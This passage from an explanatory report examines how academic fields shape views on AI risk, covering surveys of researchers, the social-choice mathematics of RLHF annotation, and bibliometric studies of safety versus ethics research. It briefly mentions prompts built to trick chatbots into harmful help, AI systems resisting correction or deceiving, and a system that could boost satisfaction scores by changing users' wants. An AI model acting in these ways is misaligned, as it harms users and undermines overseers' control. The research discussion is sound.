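Field's result seems to contradict the nuclear waste survey, in which people who knew more worried less. The results probably differ mainly because the survey's radiation questions tested reassuring facts, while Field's questions covered ideas that researchers developed to describe or respond to dangers. A fairer test for AI would also cover arguments against the danger, such as reasons to expect progress to slow down.

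### Whether knowledge or concern comes first

Even a strong correlation between knowing the arguments and being concerned could arise because learning the arguments makes people more concerned, or because people who are already concerned look for the arguments. Something else could also cause both, such as expecting very capable AI within a few years, which gives a researcher reason to worry and to read about safety.

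Some evidence suggests that learning the arguments raises concern. At the Harvard event, participants who knew least about AI risk beforehand raised their estimates most, though they had mostly heard one side's case. Selection explains the concern of the safety researchers in Field's survey at least as plausibly, because people seldom apply for an AI safety fellowship unless they are already concerned about the subject.

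To test this, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts and asked them to rate the same statements before and after. Three of the texts warned about AI or other technologies. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment could have missed a real effect, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and groups of that size can reveal only large changes. They also spent less than five minutes on the reading.

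In a better experiment, the organisers would recruit AI researchers who know little about safety research and randomly assign half of them to a course of several weeks on the best arguments for and against catastrophic risk. The other half would take an equally long course on an unrelated subject. The organisers would measure everyone's views beforehand, straight afterwards and a year later. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about a third of a point on Field's scale, they would need roughly 175 people in each group.

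The experiment would show how the arguments affect people who hear them, but not who seeks them out. To study that, researchers could survey the same doctoral students every year from the start of their studies. If concern in the first year predicted who later read about safety, that would be evidence of selection. If students' concern rose only after they read about safety, the arguments would be a more likely cause.

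Familiarity with the arguments cannot explain all the disagreement. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project understood their opponents' arguments well but barely changed their estimates.

### What people accept as evidence

Two people who know the same arguments may disagree about whether an argument is enough to establish a risk. Field quotes the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an "engineering" approach to AI safety from a "philosophy" approach. People who take the engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which of those problems will get worse. People who take the philosophy approach think about the limiting case of very advanced systems, and use thought experiments that would be implausible for today's systems.

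Several of Field's respondents rejected what they had read because of the kind of evidence it offered. One complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected that the author had extrapolated from a graph, and claimed that trends cannot be used to predict the future. That claim is too strong, because a simple rule that extended current trends did at least as well as typical forecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament. But the respondent was right that a trend can stop, and that an author who extends one should explain why it will continue.

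Solyst, Ko and Shapiro, in *Visions of Disciplinary and Education Futures with Generative AI*, looked at such reasoning across a wider range of subjects. They interviewed 17 scholars at a large American university about what generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, would mean for their disciplines. (They count 15 disciplines but list 14 departments.) The scholars' attitudes ranged from resistance to enthusiasm and did not correspond neatly to disciplines, but their reasons often came from ideas about knowledge central to their subjects.

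A linguist, for example, objected that language models capture only how word forms are distributed in text, which linguists distinguish from meaning. A scholar of design complained that a model merges material from many centuries into one snapshot and hides who made that material and with what bias. A chemist said that a year earlier they would have called AI garbage, but had changed their mind because it kept getting better. Improved performance could resolve the chemist's doubts about what the tools could do, but it would not answer the linguist's objection, which is about what language is.

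The interviews are limited evidence about disciplines. Most disciplines had only one representative, so a reader cannot tell which opinions come from the discipline and which from the person. The designer who criticised AI also admired its ability to find unexpected connections. Solyst and colleagues chose scholars who were already active in discussions of AI, and do not claim that their findings apply more widely. They asked about teaching and research rather than catastrophe. The study makes it plausible that people draw reasons from their discipline, but it offers little support for predicting their conclusions from their department.

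People within one discipline can also disagree about what an argument has to prove. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that AI could lead to an intelligence explosion, because a machine more intelligent than people could design an even more intelligent one, and so on. The argument assumes that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design the next machine. Chalmers thought the process would continue unless something prevented it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

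Another philosopher, David Thorstad, replied in 2024 that such an extraordinary claim needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have given. He pointed to research suggesting that new ideas become harder to find. For instance, keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace had come to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

A defender of Chalmers can answer that AI would also supply far more researchers. Which effect is stronger is a quantitative question, which Chan and colleagues' estimates of the returns to research effort address. But the two philosophers also disagree about who bears the burden of proof, so training in philosophy does not settle that question. Thorstad treats the lack of good evidence for rapid growth as a reason to disbelieve it, while someone who starts from Chalmers's argument expects the sceptic to show what would stop the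 process.

Judgements of risk may depend on which mistake a person most wants to avoid. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues asked scientists how they would respond if a neutral source told them that nuclear waste was more or less dangerous than they had believed. About 81% said they were likely to change their view if told it was more dangerous, and 74% if told it was less dangerous. One scientist explained in the margin that overestimating a risk is a less serious mistake than underestimating it. Fields that deal with irreversible harm may encourage this attitude more than others, though their 1991 report does not compare fields on this question.

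### Blaming the system, the user or the institution

O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers' most common worries were about what other people would do with AI. Fewer named problems with the technology or its makers, such as poor performance, opaque models or the profit motive. If training decided where people look for the causes of harm, these researchers, who mostly build or study the technology, might have been expected to worry mainly about its faults.

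The team see some signs that researchers divide up moral responsibility, answering for the research themselves and leaving society to answer for how people use the results. People may find it more comfortable to look for causes outside their own work. However, two-thirds of the researchers agreed that those who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects, so most did not put all the blame on users.

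Field's respondents also disagreed about where a catastrophe would come from. When he asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one person named the belief that it would come from rogue AI rather than from slow damage to society through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Another named the belief that people can always turn AI off, and a third said the most pressing danger was "evil corporations". All of them had experience in machine learning, so a shared technical background had not led them to agree on the source of the danger.

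### Employers and funders

In the studies of nuclear waste and GM crops, scientists' views were linked to their employers or funding even when the researchers took field into account. The link seems weaker among AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues report that people in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. They were also more likely than university researchers to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), and almost none named environmental damage (0% against 2%). These differences are small compared with the complete split between industry scientists and ecologists over GM crops.

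One question directly involved companies' commercial interests, because they save money and effort if they can train AI on text and images without asking the creators. Yet 43% of researchers in industry said that companies should need explicit permission, close to the 47% of those in universities. This is hard to explain if researchers simply adopt their employers' interests, though it is not conclusive, because some of the industry researchers may work for firms that do not train large models.

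Financial interests can also push researchers towards alarm. A safety researcher's job depends partly on funders who believe that AI is dangerous, just as a developer's may depend on investors who believe that it is manageable. Field's survey cannot show how much this matters, because the safety researchers in his sample differed from the others in their job, their reading and probably their reasons for entering the field. A better test would be to survey researchers before and after they move from a university to an AI company. Their training stays the same, so the results could show whether their views changed with the job or were already different when they applied.

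## One safety problem as three fields define it

A researcher's field affects which questions they ask about a danger, as well as how worried they are. Several fields have studied how to train a language model on human judgements of its answers. A model that has only learned to predict text will reproduce whatever is common in its training data, including abuse and bad advice, so developers ask people to judge its answers and train it to produce more of the kind those people favour. Researchers worry that the model will learn something other than what people want, or ought to want. Computer scientists have mostly asked how to turn the judgements into scores, philosophers what the scores should stand for, and social scientists where the judgements come from.

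### Computer science: from choices to scores

Developers call the standard method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps:

1. People known as annotators compare answers that a language model has given to the same prompt.
2. If several annotators judged the same answers, the developers combine their judgements.
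3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score that fits these judgements.
4. They adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly, but they use the same kind of comparisons.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, the probability that an annotator prefers A is:

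P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

Only the difference between the scores matters. The probability is 50% if they are equal, 73% if A leads by 1, and 95% if A leads by 3. Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

This works well when annotators broadly agree. Suppose instead that 60% of them rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer each answer to each of the others.

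| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B has the highest total, although most annotators prefer A to B and most prefer A to C.

The Bradley-Terry formula puts the answers in the same order. If annotators compare every pair equally often and each answer can have any score, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so an answer with more wins gets a higher score. If C's score is set at 0, A's is about 1.24 and B's about 1.55. The formula then predicts that 42% of annotators will choose A over B, but 60% actually do. Developers who train the language model to maximise the score will push it towards B.

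Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that whenever developers pool the choices of people who disagree, the resulting scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count. This voting rule gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. Developers who thought they were estimating a single human preference were therefore combining votes by a rule they had not chosen.

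B could be the right winner, since it is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. Which answer would satisfy people more on average depends on how strongly they feel, and comparisons do not show that. If the majority rates A at 10 and B at 9, and the minority rates B at 10 and A at 0, the average is 9.4 for B and 6.0 for A. If the majority rates A at 10 and B at 1, and the minority rates B at 10 and A at 8, the average is 9.2 for A and 4.6 for B. Both sets of ratings could produce the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone.

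They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the company trains the chatbot on all users' pooled choices, it will mention the grants less often. Most users will gain slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford to go.

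The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% in the example falsely report the order A, C, B, the totals become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and their favourite wins. Annotators who understood the method could therefore influence the model by misreporting their preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, which shows developers where judgements conflict. They tested it on Anthropic's published comparisons, in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in some cases and the less harmful one in others. They then took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and paired a harmful answer to each with a safe one. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases. The better of two versions of their method did so in 13% when the team judged answers by the low end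 of their range. It judged helpfulness almost as accurately as the ordinary model (66% against 68%).

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends a different voting rule, which picks an answer at random with probabilities that depend on the majority votes. If one answer beats every other by a majority, as A does in the example, the rule always picks it.

Developers can also keep the scores and change how they fit them. A real reward model calculates an answer's score from the answer's features, and this can make matters worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that, in a simple model of this kind, the standard method can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since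 shown that giving the comparisons suitable weights prevents this and makes the scores follow the majority's ranking where there is one.

The majority preferences of annotators can form a cycle, which no set of single scores can represent. If a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Some researchers have therefore stopped using one set of scores for everyone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions methods that train for whichever group the model serves worst, and others that adapt the model to each user.

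Researchers still disagree about how much the Borda result matters in practice. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how far a method can fall short of the highest possible average satisfaction. If each person supplies only one comparison, every method falls short in some cases, but the Borda count's shortfall has a limit. A later paper, listed in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in its title.

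Most of these researchers count a training method as a solution if they can prove it has a certain property, such as never overruling a unanimous vote, or if it does better in tests. They measure how well scores predict choices held back from training, or how often a harmful answer scores higher than a safe one. They usually take as given both the choices and the people who made them.

### Philosophy: what to aim at, and by what right

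A philosopher may doubt that people's choices between answers are the right target. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes AI that follows people's instructions from AI that serves their intentions, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would ideally have, their interests, or moral values. Suppose someone asks for help with an insulting letter of resignation. The rudest draft follows the instruction, but they might prefer a polite one after a night's sleep, and advice to wait may serve their interests best. An annotator told only to pick the better answer could use any of these standards, and the data would not show which.

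Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences should not be the target of alignment, because people form them from their reasons and values, and a person's preferences change with time and context. Annotators also often judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as harmlessness, rather than report what they would like for themselves, and in those cases their choices are evidence about the standard.

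In one of the paper's examples, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting the answers equally makes sense for learning what users would enjoy, but it makes less sense for deciding what the chatbot should do, because writers also have a claim, which the survey didn't cover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. For judgements of harm, they suggest giving more weight to the people most likely to suffer it.

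A well-known argument for pooling preferences uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI system follow the standard rules of rational choice, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does, then it must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, which are numbers for how much each person values an outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that rationality requires these rules. Even if it does, the theorem doesn't justify ordinary RLHF, because the sum depends on how strongly people feel and RLHF's Borda count uses only their rankings.

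Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its role. A good assistant, for example, would respect the user's values, leave hard choices to the user and refuse to help with direct harm to others. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate its standards. They might still split 60 to 40 and need a fair way to decide. But different systems could follow different standards, so a single vote would have to settle fewer disputes.

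The other half of the philosophical question is who may set the standards. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to discover the true ones. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly favors a fair process of public deliberation. Either approach makes the problem more manageable, since people have long agreed on rules for living together without agreeing on morality, but no such process exists worldwide.

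Coyne applies the question to the annotators. Developers may use them to extend their own judgement to more cases than they have time to review. They may treat the annotators' answers as evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may give the annotators authority to decide, as a kind of small legislature representing the public.

What to do about the 60 to 40 split depends on the annotators' role. If they stand in for the developers, the 40% have probably misjudged what the developers want, and the developers can overrule them. If their answers are evidence of public opinion, the split is the finding, and a reward model should preserve it. If the annotators have authority, the developers need a voting rule that the losing side has reason to accept, so the choice between A and B becomes a question of fairness.

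OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they chose annotators partly for agreeing with them. That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Coyne thinks either approach can be coherent, but he objects to companies that keep control of a model while claiming that the public or independent experts shaped it, because they then appear to share responsibility that is still theirs.

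Later writers have also questioned the alternatives to preferences. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that matching preferences is the wrong aim, but warns that people with harmful values could negotiate harmful standards. It proposes a minimum standard that no negotiation may override. That would rule out some bad outcomes, but someone still has to choose the minimum, which again raises the question of what gives them the right to do so.

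*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) points out that written principles often conflict, or favour neither of the answers being compared, so someone has to interpret them. This matters more as developers replace annotators with language models that judge answers against a list of principles. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly while using AI. A system could therefore score well on user satisfaction either by serving what users want or by changing what they want, and the score would not distinguish the two.

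In the philosophical literature, a solution is a justification that people who disagree about morality could still accept. Philosophers measure very little and instead test a proposal by working through cases and objections. This can expose an assumption that a computer scientist has built into the mathematics without noticing. But a developer who accepts the ideal of a good assistant still has to turn it into training data, and the arguments do not show whether actual users would endorse that ideal.

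### Social science: who judges, and what their answers mean

Social scientists can study an annotator's choice as they would a survey answer, starting with who gave it. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) summarises what Anthropic reported about its annotators in 2022. All were in the United States, 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a university degree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 people made the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's published data, an average of nearly 1,500 each. For Claude 4, released in 2025, Anthropic described the work and said that outside firms manage the workers, which is too little information to repeat the analysis.

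A narrow group of annotators could produce a model with narrow views. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that models trained on human feedback most closely matched the opinions of wealthier, educated and liberal Americans. The annotators may be one reason, and the text that models first learn from could be another.

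Pay affects how carefully people work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats this as a standard problem in economics, in which the annotator has to make the effort to judge well and the company cannot directly see whether they did. One solution is to make pay depend on hidden test questions. In an experiment in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), each annotator made nine comparisons, two of which were tests whose answers were almost certain according to a reward model. Such tests can catch careless workers, but contested moral questions have no certain answer, so a similar test would penalise people for sincerely holding a minority view.

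Pay varies widely. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. *GENDIS* (2026), a project that labelled YouTube comments about gender, paid annotators in India about $4.40 a day. The tasks and local wages differ, and neither project appears to have tested whether higher pay changes which answers people prefer. The effect of pay on opinions, as opposed to effort, is therefore largely unknown.

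Instructions can shape answers too. In 2022, OpenAI told its annotators to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne notes that they might have judged this by company policy, their own standards or those of the community. He thinks such vagueness may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

Some annotators may have no real opinion to report. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that many people answer survey questions even when they have no settled view, and answer differently a few months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same behaviour in two sets of ratings of AI conversations and prompts. In one set, they found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same person, and in 20% of them the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated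 the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other set, a person rated one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version at 0.

In the example of A, B and C, a 60 to 40 split between A and B could mean that 60 of 100 people firmly prefer A and the other 40 firmly prefer B, or that all 100 are unsure and would each choose A six times in ten. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same scores in both cases. A fairer voting rule helps only in the first case, while in the second the developer needs to ask a better question.

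Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Excluding them changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. That does not show that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could account for part of the link. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether excluding inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. They also accept that checking everyone's consistency would be expensive, and suggest repeating a few questions instead.

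Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, wanted to show who disagrees with whom. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers and linked every rating to a profile of the rater. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the participants came from 75 countries, wrote down how they thought AI should behave, and then rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The team encouraged conversations about values and controversial subjects, where people disagree most. However, the sample averages only 20 people per country, and only the British and American samples included groups matched to the census, so the data are weak evidence about most countries as a whole.

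Zhang and colleagues could compare countries more reliably because they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. Preferences varied widely within every country, and each had substantial numbers of people with opposing values. Even if each country had its own model, many people would therefore still get answers that reflect someone else's values.

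Social scientists would consider the problem solved if the annotators represented the right population and their answers measured what the developers intended. They measure annotators' backgrounds, how consistently they answer and how much their views vary. But even a perfect survey might show that 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B without settling whose preference should prevail.

### How survey research changed the training data

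Zhang and colleagues also used an idea from survey research to change how developers collect comparisons. Survey researchers have long known that the options on a questionnaire affect what the results seem to show about the public. In RLHF, language models write the options. If a model never produces answer A, annotators cannot choose it, and no voting rule can select it.

The team took their description of human values from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who used the World Values Survey to find the main ways in which people's values differ around the world. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual freedom. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they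 are struggling with a loss. One person would like an answer that draws on their faith, while another would like a secular one.

The team tested 21 leading models. In English, nearly all of their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, which covered only 41% of the preferences people had shown in the survey. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably help.

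To fix this, the team asked a model to write all four answers together, rather than separately, and to make them "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to train models to favour each kind of value. With the usual sets of answers, the trained models did little better than chance against the originals, even when 21 different models had written the options. With the new sets, they won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The team later used the new method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries, and published them for other researchers.

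These training experiments show that models can learn a wider range of values if the options include them. They do not show that users are happier with the result, because another language model both chose the preferred answers and judged the trained models. On a sample, that model agreed with people's labels 86% of the time about traditional and secular values, and 78% about survival and self-expression. The improvement is still large, and a better scoring formula or more annotators would not have produced it, because the team had to ask where the options came from, as a survey researcher would.

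Working across fields can also leave less room to defend each claim. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues drew on economics, psychology, philosophy and AI for their critique of preferences, and wrote it for readers from several disciplines. They note that most philosophy papers are narrower in scope, that their own arguments are relatively brief because they cover so many topics, and that they do not aim to argue decisively for any single thesis. A specialist in any one of those fields may therefore find objections that the paper does not answer.

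## Which risks each field studies

Several fields have worked on preference learning, but many risks get attention mainly from one field. Researchers can find out which risks each field studies by sorting the titles and abstracts of thousands of papers by subject. Most such studies compare AI safety research, which developed around accidents, misuse and loss of control, with AI ethics research. Their findings about what safety researchers work on differ greatly, largely because the studies define a safety paper differently.

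### What counts as a safety paper

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined whether AI safety is mainly about preventing human extinction. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large databases of academic papers for work on AI whose title, abstract or keywords included words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential works. Together, these searches gave 2,783 papers. They kept the 383 that were mainly about AI, gave the need for safe AI as a reason for the research, and offered lessons beyond a single application.

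Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails when a picture is blurred. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly, along with mathematical work on AI systems that rewrite their own code or resist correction. They conclude that AI safety continues the older tradition of engineering safety in fields such as aviation, and that people should not equate it with preventing extinction.

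The review's search terms partly explain this result. Statisticians call a method "robust" if it copes well with noisy data, so searching for that word was bound to find many papers about noise. The review also left out online forums and most preprints, where, as its authors acknowledge, much of the safety community shares its work. The review is good evidence that the peer-reviewed literature on safe AI is broad, but weaker evidence about what self-described safety researchers do.

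Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a narrower definition of safety research, counting a paper only if it was about understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems, for example against misuse or loss of control. They collected 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, seven on machine learning or language technology and three on ethics. They used one language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and another to record the subject, methods and evidence of each paper that passed.

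This produced 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety's share of all papers grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability (how models work internally), red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) or alignment training. Of the ethics papers, 42% were about fairness and discrimination and 23% about privacy and surveillance.

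Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about keeping control of AI systems, AI deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Silva and Oduro find this surprising, since safety researchers often justify their work by the danger of catastrophe. The figure is probably too low. The model gave each paper one main subject, so it may have classified a paper on detecting deception from an AI system's internal workings as interpretability. The sample also left out company reports and workshop papers, where many tests for dangerous capabilities appear. Still, researchers at these conferences rarely name catastrophe as their subject.

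A third count, *Brainrot* (2026), defined safety more broadly and found that safety papers made up about 12% of the papers at leading AI venues in 2025. The most common topics were discrimination and hate speech, and "information hazards", such as models that reveal private data. Silva and Oduro put most research on social bias under ethics instead, so discrimination is almost absent from safety research as they define it.

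### What companies publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five AI companies and six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They then used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety or reliability and sort them into eight topics. They split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

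The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which mostly happen before a model's release. Research on bias came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to eight areas of risk that arise once AI is in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. Words linked to misinformation appeared in 8 of 1,527 company papers (0.5%) and 53 of 3,578 university papers (1.5%).

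One of the eight, accuracy, took up a larger share of the companies' papers than of the universities'. Hallucinations and similar errors featured in 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of university papers, calculated from the published counts. Some of the other counts may be too low. The search for medical papers used terms such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could have missed a paper that mentioned only patients. The team also excluded system cards, the documents in which companies report tests of new models, including how persuasive the models are.

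Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that puts existential risk first, but they did not test either explanation. Counting papers would not be enough to tell the two apart, because either motive could lead to more research on alignment training. This training makes a chatbot easier to sell, and someone worried about losing control of AI would also want to improve it.

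### Who works with whom

Researchers can also measure how separate two fields are by looking at who writes papers together. In a co-authorship network, each researcher is a point, and a line joins any two people who have written a paper together. Suppose three safety researchers have all written papers with one another, three ethics researchers have done the same, and one safety researcher has written a paper with one ethics researcher. Six of the seven lines (86%) are within a group. If all 15 possible pairs were equally likely to write together, the expected share would be 40%, so the groups are clearly separate. Their only link would disappear if either member of the mixed pair left.

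In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) built such a network from papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched 102,329 papers for 216 keywords linked to safety or ethics, and used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords and 609 had both. The network covered the 4,564 authors who wrote at least two of these papers.

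By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. If authors who used only one field's keywords had chosen partners at random among themselves, the share would have been about half, based on the sizes of the two groups.

To test whether a few prolific people were responsible for most of the contact between the fields, Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, about 9% of the network, and measured again. The share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7%, and the share that crossed between fields fell from about 17% to 9%. The divide is wider among the remaining authors, so it does not depend on a few prominent people who collaborate only within their own field.

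A few researchers have a great many co-authors, which explains most of the concentration Roytburg and Miller found in the links between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two groups, which they present as a sign that contact between the fields is fragile. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of the concentration would exist without any divide between the fields.

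The distances between researchers also suggest a modest gap between safety and ethics. A chain of at most five steps connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

The network also doesn't show how much each side knows about the other's work, since people can read and use research by someone they have never worked with. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined this in 3,555 papers. Of these, 1,775 came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 came from their earlier review and from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. This time they included preprints. They used a language model to score the full text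 of each paper on how far it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' ideas, and they checked a sample of the scores themselves.

In 95.4% of the papers, the authors did neither to any great extent. Only 59 papers did both. In another 32, the authors mainly attacked the other field's approach. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to do this. Safety papers referred to the other field more often than ethics papers did (40% against 25%), though usually in passing.

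Much of this is ordinary specialisation. A paper on recognising blurred images has no particular reason to discuss discrimination. The 59 papers that engaged closely with both fields often concerned human values. About 31% of them dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the papers that kept to one field. None dealt with resistance to attacks, compared with about 20% of the papers that kept to one field. The two fields seem most likely to overlap on the question of whose values an AI system should follow, which also brought philosophers and computer scientists together on preference learning.

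### How a focus sustains itself

A field can keep concentrating on a problem for reasons unrelated to the problem's importance. Suppose a problem is easy to measure, and someone releases a benchmark, a standard test that scores each method. Researchers can then show that their method scores higher than the last one, and reviewers can check the claim quickly, so papers on the problem are easier to publish. Publications help researchers win grants and university posts. The new professors teach the problem they know to their students, who start with the existing benchmark.

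A difference in how quickly researchers can publish on two problems is enough to start this process, even if nobody has decided that one problem is more important. Suppose 100 researchers divide equally between a problem with a benchmark and one that requires months of interviews. If each person publishes three papers a year on the first problem or one on the second, 75% of the papers will be about the first. If universities then fill posts in proportion to papers, 75% of the next generation will work on the first problem and will publish 90% of the papers.

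Silva and Oduro's results fit this account. They found that 94% of safety papers used automated measurements, about 1% studied people, and fewer than 1% used evidence from deployed systems. For ethics papers, the figures were 69%, 11% and 5%. However, the same pattern would appear if automated tests were the best way to study most safety problems. To test the account, researchers would have to follow several problems for years, before and after a benchmark was released, to see whether grants and jobs followed.

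A popular safety benchmark can also measure something other than safety. In 2024 a team that included Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, found that scores on many common safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable in general. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement as a safety achievement, which the team called "safetywashing".

Communities and funders can also reinforce a focus on particular risks. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI safety researchers form an "epistemic community", a network of people who share beliefs about what matters and how to study it. They described how online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions draw people in and spread the community's ideas. According to Silva and Oduro's summary of this work, the community developed mainly outside universities, and its members share a commitment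 to preventing long-term and catastrophic risks, use similar methods and rely on overlapping funding sources.

As with the summit on existential risk, agreement within such a community is weaker evidence than it looks, but its members may still be right. Research on a danger needs funding before the subject becomes respectable, and the first donors will usually be people who already take the danger seriously. The ethics papers that never mention safety show that safety researchers are not the only ones who keep to their own circle.

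Some of the people most worried about extinction justify their priorities by the size of the possible loss. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that once humans are extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton similarly called the prospect of digital intelligence replacing humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Ahmed and colleagues object that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, though neither Tegmark nor Hinton was responding to them.

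If extinction is at all likely, the size of the harm is a good reason to fund research on it. But the best way to divide research money also depends on how much difference the research would make. A million dollars may do more good against a smaller harm that people already know how to reduce.

### Who should choose the problems

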